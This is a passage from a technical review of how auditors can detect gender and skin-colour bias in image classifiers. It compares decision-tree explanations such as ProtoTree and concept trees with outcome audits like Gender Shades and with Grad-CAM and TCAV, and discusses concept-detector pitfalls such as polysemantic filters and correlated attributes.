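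This is stronger evidence than most of the methods in earlier sections provide, but an auditor should interpret it cautiously. The experiment tests groups of features, so it cannot show that any one feature in a group matters. Hada and colleagues also added a small positive amount to the features that favour the desired branch, so a changed answer may show only that those features are enough to produce a label, not that the network normally relies on them. And a list of features with hundreds of zeros may be unlike any that a real picture produces, so the network's response to it may not reflect its ordinary behaviour.

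The check also works even if nobody knows what the features represent. An auditor could find the 200 features behind "nurse", silence them and see the label disappear without learning whether they detect hair, a uniform or the green wall. Hada and colleagues describe what such groups encode as an open research problem. One advantage of their method over the tree of object-part contributions is that it leaves the network unchanged. The auditor needs only access to the activations and a set of labelled pictures.

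### Neural-backed decision trees

If a tree can replace a network's final layers, designers can also build it into the classifier from the start and use it for the classification. For a long time the obstacle was low accuracy. According to AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), ordinary decision trees trail neural networks by up to 40 per cent on image datasets. Several hybrids of trees and networks have since closed most of that gap.

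Wan and colleagues build the neural-backed decision tree from the last layer of a trained network. That layer has one list of weights for each class, and a class's score is the sum of the features multiplied by those weights. Classes whose images produce similar features tend to have similar weights. A clustering program joins the two most similar classes, then keeps joining the next most similar pair of classes or groups until a single root remains. Each inner node receives the average of the weights of all the classes below it.

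At each node, the program computes a score for every child from the child's weights and turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, as in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree. The tree can therefore still choose the right class when a node near the root gives the wrong child a slightly higher probability, if a later node gives the right child a much higher one. Wan and colleagues name the inner nodes using WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. For example, a node with "dog" and "cat" below it is named "mammal", the closest term that covers both.

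These names can mislead because the network groups classes by appearance, not meaning. It may group birds with planes because both appear against the sky, and WordNet has no noun for things seen against the sky. Wan and colleagues tested some of the names on pictures of kinds of objects absent from the network's training data. A node named "animal or vehicle" sent only 74.8 per cent of these pictures to the correct side.

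The tree comes close to the original network's accuracy, and sometimes exceeds it, but only after additional training. Wan and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards correct decisions along the path through the tree, then retrain or fine-tune the whole network with it. The table shows the effect of this training on a ResNet-18.

| Pictures | Original network (per cent) | Tree without the added loss | Tree with the added loss |
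|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.97 | 94.38 | 94.82 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.92 | 61.93 | 77.09 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 64.13 | 45.51 | 64.23 |

On the full ImageNet, with a stronger network, the retrained tree reached 76.60 per cent and the original network 77.23.

The middle column shows the results for a network that already exists. With 100 classes, a tree built from the unaltered network is 14 points less accurate than the network, so the two must often give different labels. The accurate tree in the last column describes a new network with new weights. With ten classes the loss is small even without retraining, and an auditor could build such a tree for a finished classifier. But its splits would only show which classes the network treats as similar, and would not refer to features of the picture, such as hair or wheels. A tree for the hospital classifier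 would have a single split, between doctor and nurse, and would not explain how the network chooses between them, which is what the auditor wants to know.

In one survey by Wan and colleagues, respondents saw three pictures and had to use the explanations to find the one the classifier had labelled wrongly. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses with the tree's decisions and in 87 with heat maps. Guessing would have given about 200, so the tree helped only modestly, partly because the survey left out the last decision on each path, where more than a third of the tree's errors occur. In another survey, the pictures were so blurred that people had to rely on the classifiers. They agreed with the tree in 52 per cent of responses, although it was right for only 30 per cent of the pictures. Wan and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but for someone looking for faults it is at least as much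 a reason for caution.

### ProtoTree

Nauta and colleagues put visible features into the splits. Their classifier, ProtoTree, passes a picture through a CNN that describes each position on a 7-by-7 grid with a list of numbers, 256 of them in the version for birds. Each node of the tree holds a prototype, which is a list of the same length. The program measures the distance d between the prototype and the most similar position in the picture, and the picture takes the "present" branch with probability

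p = e^(−d)

The score is 1 for a perfect match, about 0.5 at a distance of 0.7, and 0.05 at a distance of 3. The program searches all 49 positions, so it can match a red throat wherever it appears in the image. This solves the problem Frosst and Hinton's templates had with photographs.

Training adjusts the CNN's filters and the prototypes together, using only the class labels. Afterwards, the program replaces each prototype with the closest matching patch from the training images, so every node shows a small piece of a real photograph. It also removes leaves that favour no class. For 200 bird species, this left about 202 prototypes, and a typical prediction used only eight.

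Nauta and colleagues report that a single ProtoTree reached an accuracy of 82.2 per cent on the birds and 86.6 per cent on 196 types of car. The best classifiers in their comparison without a readable structure reached 87.5 and 93.8 per cent. Averaging five ProtoTrees raised accuracy to 87.2 and 91.5 per cent, but a reader then has about a thousand prototypes to examine. ProtoTree is soft during training, and Nauta and colleagues tested whether it could follow a single path afterwards. On the birds, choosing the most probable leaf gave the same label as the full soft tree for 99.9 per cent of the pictures. This figure measures the tree's agreement with a simplified version of itself, not with another network.

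In ProtoTree, an unwanted feature appeared as a split, although nobody had planted it or listed it in advance. One node distinguishes the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern by a green leaf, because the terns in the training pictures usually have sky or water around them. This finding is certain in a way that a surrogate's cannot be, since the split is part of the classifier itself. But Nauta and colleagues note that prototypes near the root are sometimes hard to interpret, and that it is not always clear why a picture counts as similar to a prototype. For example, a person may see a leaf in a patch where the classifier responds only to green.

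An auditor cannot obtain a ProtoTree from a finished network, because the filters and the tree are trained together. To use one, the hospital would have to replace its classifier. Nauta and colleagues mention that a ProtoTree could learn from an existing network's predictions, but it would still use its own filters and could arrive at the same labels using different features. If a ProtoTree trained on the hospital's portraits split on long hair, the auditor would know that hair is a useful cue in those portraits, but not whether the hospital's own network uses it.

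### Hybrids made from a finished network

In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) keep the convolutional layers of a trained CNN and replace the rest with a sparse oblique tree. Unlike the tree of Hada and colleagues, this one learns from the network's outputs.

In the original method, the root tends to use many more features than the splits near the leaves. It handles all the training pictures, so a small improvement in its decisions outweighs the penalty on extra weights. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore also multiply the penalty for each split by N^α, where N is the number of pictures that reach it. With α = 0 the penalty is unchanged, and with α = 1 the penalty per picture is the same everywhere in the tree.

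They tested the hybrid on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. With α = 1, a tree with 12 leaves had an error of 11.7 per cent, about one percentage point more than the original LeNet-5. The tree had 1,298 non-zero weights, compared with 59,134 in the layers it replaced. The best CART tree had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4 per cent. Harder splits also used more of the 400 features. Separating sneakers from bags took 32, and separating coats from shirts took 193.

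Each feature in the last convolutional layer depends only on a certain region of the picture, called its receptive field, so it is possible to trace the parts of a picture that each split relies on. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán map these parts by adding up the receptive fields of all the features in a split, weighted by importance. The map for the split between shoes and bags concentrates on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. One oddly shaped bag had no such corner, and both the network and the tree labelled it a shoe. When the researchers drew the corner in, both labelled it correctly. This is only one picture, but the test is a good one because it changes something visible and checks the original network as well as the tree.

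They object that soft trees send every picture through every node, which makes the tree a black box again, and that turning a soft tree into an ordinary one lowers accuracy considerably. The first objection applies to any tree that averages its leaves. ProtoTree's results count against the second, since its accuracy on the birds fell only from 82.20 to 82.07 per cent when each picture took the more probable branch at every node.

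As a new classifier, the hybrid helps an auditor no more than ProtoTree does, because the hospital's network would still use its own final layers to make decisions. But the tree inside the hybrid is also a surrogate for those layers, so it can help explain an existing network to the extent that the two agree. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report similar error rates but don't report fidelity. The choice of training labels matters more here than it did for Hada and colleagues, because the network misclassifies roughly 4 per cent of the 60,000 training pictures, so a tree trained on the network's predictions would have some 2,600 of its mistakes to learn from.

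The convolutional layers stay fixed during tree training because the abrupt splits of an oblique tree provide no gradient for adjusting the filters. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán list joint training of the network and the tree as future work. Joint training might make the hybrid more accurate, but it would change the original network's filters, so the tree would no longer provide evidence about that network.

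## Comparing outcomes between groups instead of reading explanations

A decision tree gives an auditor only indirect evidence of discrimination, and that evidence is only as good as the tree's fidelity to the network and the accuracy of the names on its splits. The rival view is that an auditor should measure the harm directly by collecting pictures of men and women whose jobs are known, running the network on them, and comparing its error rates for the two groups.

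Such an audit of the hospital classifier requires no activations, concepts or surrogate. It works on the network the hospital already uses, and even on a commercial service that returns only labels. It also detects the effect of proxies nobody has thought of. If the network mislabels women doctors, their error rate rises whether the cause is hair length, lipstick or the green wall. The result is a number, so the hospital can compare it with a limit set in advance.

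*FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read pictures of the retina, defines the usual measures of difference between groups. The accuracy gap is the difference in the share of correct labels. If "doctor" is the positive answer, the true-positive gap is the difference in how often the network recognises male and female doctors, and the false-positive gap is the difference in how often it labels male and female nurses "doctor". The equalised odds gap is the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps. *FOCUS* warns that these measures are descriptive and do not estimate causes.

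### Gender Shades and later audits

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial services that label faces as male or female. In two existing collections of test pictures, 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a service could do badly on darker skin and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which Buolamwini and Gebru combined into "lighter" and "darker". The table shows the percentage of people each service mislabelled.

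| Group | Share of the pictures | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 100 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Comparing skin types alone would have hidden much of the problem. Face++ mislabelled 16.5 per cent of darker-skinned people, but almost all of those it mislabelled were women. The European portraits also tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the photographs were more uniform. There, Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and no one in the other groups.

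According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the companies in the audit updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps. Regulators use similar evidence. US authorities barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities (Federation of American Scientists, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*).

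An audit does not show why the gap exists. Buolamwini and Gebru caution that darker skin may correlate with face shapes or styles that were rare in the training data. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues examined a later version of IBM's service, which still classified only 82.5 per cent of dark-skinned women correctly. They lightened the skin in photographs of 212 dark-skinned women. This corrected the label for only five or nine of them, depending on the method, so skin colour itself had little effect.

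The service was right about 92 per cent of long-haired dark-skinned women but only 75 per cent of short-haired ones, so hair length seemed a more likely cause. Yet the gap remained when Muthukumar and colleagues trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. One of these classifiers was right about 66 per cent of dark-skinned women and 80 per cent of light-skinned women. The gap can therefore arise without hair, although IBM's service may still have used it. Muthukumar and colleagues instead suspect the structure of the lips, eyes and cheeks, partly because of explanations of another network.

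Recent audits still find large gaps, especially in small groups. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) combined attributes such as race and age with conditions such as lighting and blur. On one face dataset, a ResNet-50 trained to classify gender was 92.34 per cent accurate overall but only 65.91 per cent accurate in the worst group. Bright lighting alone lowered accuracy to 86.59 per cent. A transformer reached 93.67 per cent overall and 74.19 per cent in its worst group, so the problem is not limited to CNNs.

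The worst-group figures are less certain than they look. A result of 65.91 per cent matches 29 correct labels out of 44, so the group may be very small, and the lowest result among many small groups will be partly due to chance. Gaps can also shrink because overall accuracy falls. This accounted for nearly a third of the reduction when one training method cut this gap from 26.43 to 16.68 points.

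The trend is better in some commercial applications. Differences between demographic groups are shrinking among the newest programs that estimate age from a face, according to *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, Biometric Update's summary of tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Grad-CAM and TCAV

The inventors of two popular explanation methods have argued that their methods can uncover bias as well. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, produce a heat map for a single prediction. They take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and compute the gradient of the class score at every position. The average gradient over a map, α, says how strongly that filter favours the class. The heat map is then

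L = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

where A¹, A² and so on are the feature maps. Suppose a layer has two filters with α values of 2 and −1 for "nurse". Where a portrait shows hair, they output 3 and 1, so the sum is 5 and the area lights up. Where it shows a stethoscope, they output 1 and 4. The sum is −2, which ReLU sets to zero, so the area stays dark. The map is coarse, for example 14 by 14 positions, and the program enlarges it to cover the photograph.

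Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures per class from an image search. In these pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The network's accuracy was good on further pictures from the search engine but only 82 per cent on a separate test. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several women doctors "nurse". After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test was 90 per cent.

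This is a success, but comparing the errors for men and women would have suggested the same fix. A heat map that highlights a face is also weak evidence of bias on its own, since a fair network might look at faces too.

TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) present in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measures how a chosen concept affects a whole class. The user collects example pictures of the concept, such as women, and a set of other pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the direction in which it finds more of the concept is a list of numbers v. For each picture of a class, the program then computes

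S = g·v

where g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and g is (2, −1), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S, so an effect of 0.001 counts as much as an effect of 10. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 50 per cent.

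Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in widely used networks. They also ran a controlled test using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on the images. Some networks learned from captions that always named the object correctly, and others from captions that were often wrong. The researchers then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out what it relied on. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people judged the same question from heat maps made by two methods other than Grad-CAM, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

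### Networks with known degrees of bias

A method can detect a strong bias without showing how strong it is. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) tested whether Grad-CAM and TCAV show the degree of bias. They downloaded 1,600 pictures of doctors and nurses, 200 for each combination of job, sex and skin colour. They retrained AlexNet five times, each time with a different share of men among the doctors and an equal share of women among the nurses, and kept skin colour balanced. The table shows the percentage of each group that the networks labelled correctly.

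| Men among the doctors in training (per cent) | Male doctors | Female doctors | Male nurses | Female nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.0 | 62.8 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| 75 | 77.8 | 72.9 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| 50 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 77.3 | 72.1 |
| 25 | 71.4 | 77.5 | 84.4 | 72.1 |
| 0 | 66.7 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 53.5 |

The network in the top row learned only from male doctors and female nurses, and it labels men "doctor" and women "nurse" too often. Yet if both jobs are equally common, it correctly classifies 69.0 per cent of the men and 70.2 per cent of the women. The gap is only about one point because its higher accuracy on male doctors nearly offsets its lower accuracy on male nurses. The bias is obvious within each job, where accuracy differs by 18.2 points between male and female doctors and by 20.5 points between male and female nurses. Tong and Kagal's figure for unfairness, 19.4, is the average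 of these two differences.

An audit therefore has to choose carefully which errors to compare and which pictures to test on. When the test pictures had the same imbalance as the training pictures, this network scored 79.3 per cent and the balanced network scored 77.8 per cent. A hospital that tested both only on typical staff photographs might have preferred the imbalanced network.

Tong and Kagal then examined 50 heat maps per group, or 200 for each network. They classed a heat map as indicating bias if it highlighted the face, the head or hair, or headwear associated with one sex, such as a hijab but not a surgical cap. For TCAV, they collected 100 pictures of men and 100 of women. Their TCAV-based score is the difference between the scores for "men" and "women", averaged over the two jobs.

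| Men among the doctors in training (per cent) | Measured unfairness | Heat maps indicating bias (per cent) | Difference in error rates among those heat maps | TCAV-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.4 | 19 | 59.6 | 44.0 |
| 75 | 3.7 | 20 | 15.7 | 37.5 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 16 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 25 | 9.2 | 18 | 17.6 | 32.5 |
| 0 | 25.9 | 19 | 39.3 | 34.5 |

When measured unfairness falls from 19.4 to 2.0, the share of suspicious heat maps falls only from 19 to 16 per cent. An auditor who saw 16 per cent for the hospital classifier could not tell whether this was normal, because there would be no unbiased version of the network to compare it with. With 200 heat maps per network, a difference of three points could easily be chance, but a true difference of up to about ten points would also fit the data. A moderate effect is therefore possible, but an auditor with a similar number of heat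 maps could not rely on it to detect unfairness.

The fourth column tracks the degree of bias more closely. For each job, it shows how much more often the network mislabelled one sex than the other among people whose heat maps indicate bias. But this requires knowing every person's sex and true job, and anyone with that information could calculate the error rates directly. Some of the groups are also tiny. The most extreme network, for instance, mislabelled seven of the eight female doctors whose heat maps indicated bias.

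The TCAV-based score separates the balanced network from the other four, so it might help detect unfairness. But it does not reliably measure how unfair a network is, since it is 37.5 where unfairness is 3.7 and 34.5 where unfairness is 25.9. In the network trained only on male doctors and female nurses, the concept "men" scored 100 per cent for "doctor" but also 98 per cent for "nurse". TCAV tests each class score separately and does not measure the size of an effect, so the concept may have raised the "doctor" score a lot and the "nurse" score very little. The TCAV scores would not show which label men were more likely to get.

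Small differences in the measured unfairness are unreliable too. The reported figure for the balanced network is 2.0, but the accuracies in the first table give 4.0, slightly more than for the network with 75 per cent men. Each sex had at most 400 pictures per job, including those used for training, so gaps of two to four points could be due to chance.

The 37.5 can also be read more charitably. That network learned from three times as many male as female doctors, and it may well have become sensitive to sex without this changing many of its labels. Tong and Kagal judge an explanation by whether it recovers the difference in accuracy. This is the right standard for measuring how many people the network mislabels, but a harsh one for detecting whether it uses sex at all.

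They used their second collection, of basketball and volleyball players, to test two biases at once. They trained a network on data that favoured men and red jerseys for "basketball" to the same extent. Most heat maps highlighted the jersey and shorts. This correctly reflected the stronger effect of jersey colour on accuracy, but the effect of sex was hard to estimate from the maps. In the hospital classifier, a strong reliance on uniforms could hide a weaker reliance on hair in the same way.

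Tong and Kagal conclude that explanations estimate the degree of bias worse than an audit does and save little work. Checking a heat map takes about as long as labelling the sex of the person pictured, and collecting pictures for TCAV takes about as long as collecting them for an audit. Their evidence comes from an old network, one training run for each degree of bias, and attributes that are easy to see. Results on text are more encouraging for explanations. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports that in hate-speech classifiers, some explanation methods give scores that correlate strongly with unfair treatment of individual texts.

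### What carries over to concept trees

A concept tree can have some of the problems that Tong and Kagal found, although they did not test any trees. Chyung and colleagues' detectors are the same kind as TCAV's, so they depend just as much on their example pictures, which can be contaminated. Most people in Tong and Kagal's pictures of men and women were white, so the concepts measured race as well as sex. This raised the scores for "volleyball" but not for "basketball". A split labelled "woman" could also measure race as well as sex.

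Concepts also transferred badly between kinds of picture. Tong and Kagal first tried using portraits from an existing collection, but the concepts learned from them performed poorly on full-body photographs. A "long hair" detector trained on close-up portraits may therefore not work on full-length pictures of hospital staff.

TCAV's failure to measure the degree of bias may not carry over to decision trees. TCAV tests whether a small step towards a concept would raise a score, while a tree learner measures how well the concept separates the labels the network gives. Suppose a tree could split on sex with a perfect detector, and all four groups in Tong and Kagal's first table were the same size. The network trained only on male doctors would label 62.0 per cent of the men and 42.7 per cent of the women "doctor", and the split would lower the Gini impurity by about 0.019. For the balanced network,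 the reduction would be about 0.0008. The reduction therefore rises steeply with the bias, but even 0.019 is small beside the 0.333 for the wheel question, and the tree might use other questions instead.

So Tong and Kagal's results are a reason to doubt the untested claim that concept trees reveal bias, but they do not refute it.

### What an audit has to know beforehand

The main objection to auditing is that it can only compare groups that somebody has defined and labelled. Labels for sex or skin colour are often missing, and assigning them from appearance can be unreliable or intrusive. Suitable pictures are also scarce. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) examined widely used face datasets, including some built for fairness testing, and found few people in the darker half of a ten-step skin-tone scale.

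The number of groups also grows quickly when attributes are combined. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so the 1,270 photographs in *Gender Shades* would average little more than one per group.

More importantly, the auditor has to suspect the right attribute. An auditor would have had little reason to compare horse pictures with and without a copyright tag before SpRAy's heat maps drew attention to the tag. *ViG-Bias* (2024) describes a way to search for such cases without labels for protected attributes. It uses a vision-language model's text explanations to help find and describe groups of pictures on which a classifier does badly.

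But explanations also depend on what people expect. Tong and Kagal point out that someone has to find a highlighted feature suspicious, or think of testing a concept, before either method can reveal a bias. They add that people looking for objects will overlook biases that affect the whole picture, such as poor image quality. In some of the chest X-ray tests in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), Grad-CAM highlighted seemingly random parts of the body. This suggests that the network relied on texture and brightness, which have no clear location.

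In *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models*, Mahadev and Chakravarti (2021) ran a general image classifier on 74 portraits and compared its labels with the sex each person had stated. It mislabelled 23 of the 41 women and none of the 33 men. They then used LIME to look for the reason. The highlighted areas included eyes, chins, cheekbones and a patch of background. The classifier also seemed to use hair texture, but the researchers could not tell how. The error counts showed a clear disparity even in this small sample, but the explanations produced only guesses about its cause.

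Knowing what causes a classifier's answers would not remove the need to compare outcomes between groups. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in celebrity portraits while leaving other features alone. An ordinary classifier of blond hair changed its answer for 10.26 per cent of the edited pictures. Special training reduced this to 2.53 per cent, so the classifier depended much less on sex itself. Yet the equalised odds gap between men and women rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex but stay the same in the edited pictures.

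If the hospital classifier relied on hair length, it could pass such an editing test and still mislabel many women doctors. An audit would detect the errors, and a tree with a split on long hair could suggest the reason. The auditor could then check this by comparing error rates for long-haired and short-haired doctors of each sex. An explanation used this way only has to suggest what to measure, so it can be useful even if it gives little information about how biased the classifier is.

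## Whether a split means what its label says

If an auditor uses a tree to decide what to measure, the labels on its splits have to be right. A split on "long hair" in the hospital's tree would lead the auditor to compare long-haired and short-haired staff, and this comparison would miss the problem if the split depended on something else. A label can mislead in three ways. The filter behind it may respond to several unrelated things. The detector may respond to something that merely accompanies the named concept. The detector may also correctly identify the concept in the image even though the network does not use it.

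### Filters with more than one meaning

Polysemantic filters are mainly a problem for trees that give each filter one name, as CNN2DT's do. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* examines a filter in a ResNet-50 that responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. *PURE* (2024) reports another that responds to printed letters and orcas. If a tree split on the clock-and-cauliflower filter and labelled the split "clock", cauliflowers would take the same branch as clocks, and readers couldn't tell this from the label.

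According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the main cause is that a network has more features to represent than neurons. Two things that rarely appear in the same picture can share a filter with little interference. Sharing can also arise by chance, or because features occur together in the training data. Correlated features are more worrying for an audit, since a filter that responded to both long hair and the green wall would look like a good detector for either.

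To find mixed filters, *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* looks for filters that contribute to two classes, then compares their inputs from the preceding layer. If a filter detects the same thing in both classes, its inputs should be similar. For clocks and cauliflowers, the inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.47, below the chosen cut-off of 0.5. The method then replaces the filter with two copies, each without the inputs that matter mainly for the other class, and adds a correction that keeps the network's output the same. Averaged over all the mixed filters in one late layer, this separated the classes cleanly, with the copies responding to their own class at 114 and 125 per cent of the original strength and to the other class at −9 and −21 per cent. But if a filter mixed hair with the green wall, both features would support "nurse", so a method that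 looks for filters shared between classes would not flag it.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, collected the 50 image patches that activated each filter most and checked whether they fell into distinct groups. One filter's patches divided about 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage, so either name would be wrong for about half of its strongest responses. Such divisions were more pronounced in the last block of a ResNet-50 than in the block before it, and most trees take their inputs from late layers. The measure is rough because part of it depends on how clearly a language model can name each group, and the scores from two such models correlated at only about 0.21. The strongest responses may also be a poor guide to what a tree's split responds to, because the split's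 threshold can be much lower, and at that level the filter may respond to other things.

A label can also fit loosely. Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptFlow*, attached named concepts to single filters and found "quadrupedal" among the concepts that led to "seal". They suggest that seals have four limbs and often hold their bodies like four-legged land animals. Even if so, a reader would expect the label to mean an animal that walks on four legs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that networks may represent concepts that people have no word for, in which case any label is only an approximation.

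### Concepts that occur together

Detectors that combine many filters can avoid the clock-and-cauliflower problem and still go wrong. Suppose the hospital classifier labels a portrait "nurse" whenever it shows long hair and "doctor" whenever it does not, and gives each label to 500 of 1,000 portraits. The tree-growing program can choose between two detectors. The "woman" detector agrees with the network's label on 90 per cent of the portraits. The "long hair" detector is noisier and agrees on 85 per cent. If each detector errs equally often on both labels, the impurities after the split are

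"woman": 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

"long hair": 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255

The program therefore puts "woman?" at the root, although the network uses only hair. Checking fidelity would not reveal the error, because the wrong split has the higher fidelity, 90 per cent against 85.

If the "woman" detector itself makes no mistakes, the portraits divide as follows.

| Portraits | Number | Network's label | Tree's label |
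|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired women | 450 | nurse | nurse |
| Short-haired women | 50 | doctor | nurse |
| Long-haired men | 50 | nurse | doctor |
| Short-haired men | 450 | doctor | doctor |

An auditor should look at the 100 portraits on which tree and network disagree before believing the label, because they would reveal the mistake at once. Growing the tree further might not help. If the two detectors err independently, splitting the "woman" branch on "long hair" lowers its impurity from 0.18 to about 0.134, but "nurse" remains the majority on both sides, so the split would seem to make no difference.

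The concept tree still points to the people who suffer, since most of the doctors with long hair are probably women. But the hospital would learn the wrong cause and might try to correct the wrong thing.

The overlap in this example is invented, but real collections have similar ones. In CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity portraits that many of these studies use, most of the blond people are women, as *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) points out. Such overlaps also affect the detectors. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) trained linear detectors for CelebA's 40 labelled attributes. The detectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in similar directions, giving similar weights to the same activations, because both attributes are associated with men. When the researchers pushed an image generator's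 internal activations in the "necktie" direction, the people in the resulting pictures gained neckties, but also moustaches and glasses.

This makes the reverse error possible, where a split with a harmless label reflects a protected attribute. Suppose the hospital classifier decides purely by sex, the "woman" detector agrees with it on 85 per cent of portraits, and the absence of a necktie agrees with it on 90 per cent. The impurities are the same as before with the roles exchanged, so the tree splits on neckties, and a reader may attribute the split to the dress code. If the "necktie" detector also responds to moustaches, the split can separate men from women when nobody is wearing a tie.

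Many other harmless-sounding labels could also stand in for gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test on four image collections that researchers use to measure gender bias. Each classifier had to predict a person's gender from only one of the picture's other properties (colours, lighting, objects or background). Objects predicted gender best, while lighting was close to useless in three of the four collections. A split on a handbag or a tool may therefore be a split on sex, so the auditor has to check the proportion of women on each branch even if the label doesn't mention sex.

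Better training pictures can remove part of the overlap. Delzer and Bender explain that the examples with and without a concept usually need to come from the same class. If the "long hair" detector is trained only on pictures of nurses, it cannot use the uniform to recognise long hair. But most long-haired nurses are women, so the examples would also need to be balanced by sex. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Concept activation vectors* that a detector's direction can depend strongly on the pictures without the concept, which researchers choose rather arbitrarily. For instance, a "woman" detector trained against landscapes may learn little more than to recognise a person.

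Erogullari and colleagues instead correct the detectors after training, by minimising

Loss = usual loss + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is the direction of one detector, and I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero if all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. The number α sets the weight of this penalty relative to detecting the concepts correctly. With a suitable α, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular and the detectors stayed about as good on average, but individual detectors changed. In one network, the "pale skin" detector improved most and the "young" detector deteriorated most.

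In the image generator, the corrected "necktie" direction added neckties with much less effect on the rest of the face. The benefit for a tree is less certain, because perpendicular directions keep a change in one concept from affecting another but do not change which things appear together in the pictures. As the example shows, a tree can still choose a perfect "woman" detector over a noisy "long hair" detector.

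### Concepts the network ignores

A network's activations contain much information that never affects its output. A detector can identify this information correctly, and the tree may then split on it if it correlates with the network's labels.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated the problem with a VGG-16 that classifies skin lesions. They pasted the image of a microscope lens into some of the audit pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer. The network had never seen the lens in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. Yet a standard linear detector made the lens look more important the more closely it was associated with melanoma in the audit pictures. The lens's share reached 12 per cent of the total importance divided among 18 concepts and classes.

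Their own method, ICON, asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for once the others are known. The shares add up to one:

share of concept 1 + share of concept 2 + … + share of the true class + unexplained share = 1

The program first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it takes the concepts in order of weight, largest first, and credits each with only the variation that the earlier ones don't account for. Suppose sex alone accounts for 30 per cent of the variation and income alone for 10 per cent, but income adds only 1 per cent once sex is known. If sex has the larger weight, it is credited with 30 per cent and income with 1 per cent, whereas separate detectors would have made both look important.

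ICON gave the lens less than 1 per cent of the importance in the last two layers of the network that had never seen it. When Rane and colleagues trained other networks with the lens on up to 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures, its share of the importance in the output rose to 43 per cent. They also found the lens in the early layers of every network whose layers they compared, because it was in the picture, but the network that had not learned to use it filtered it out before the output. Chyung and colleagues took their best detectors from the third of four blocks, so their tree could contain concepts that the fourth block discards.

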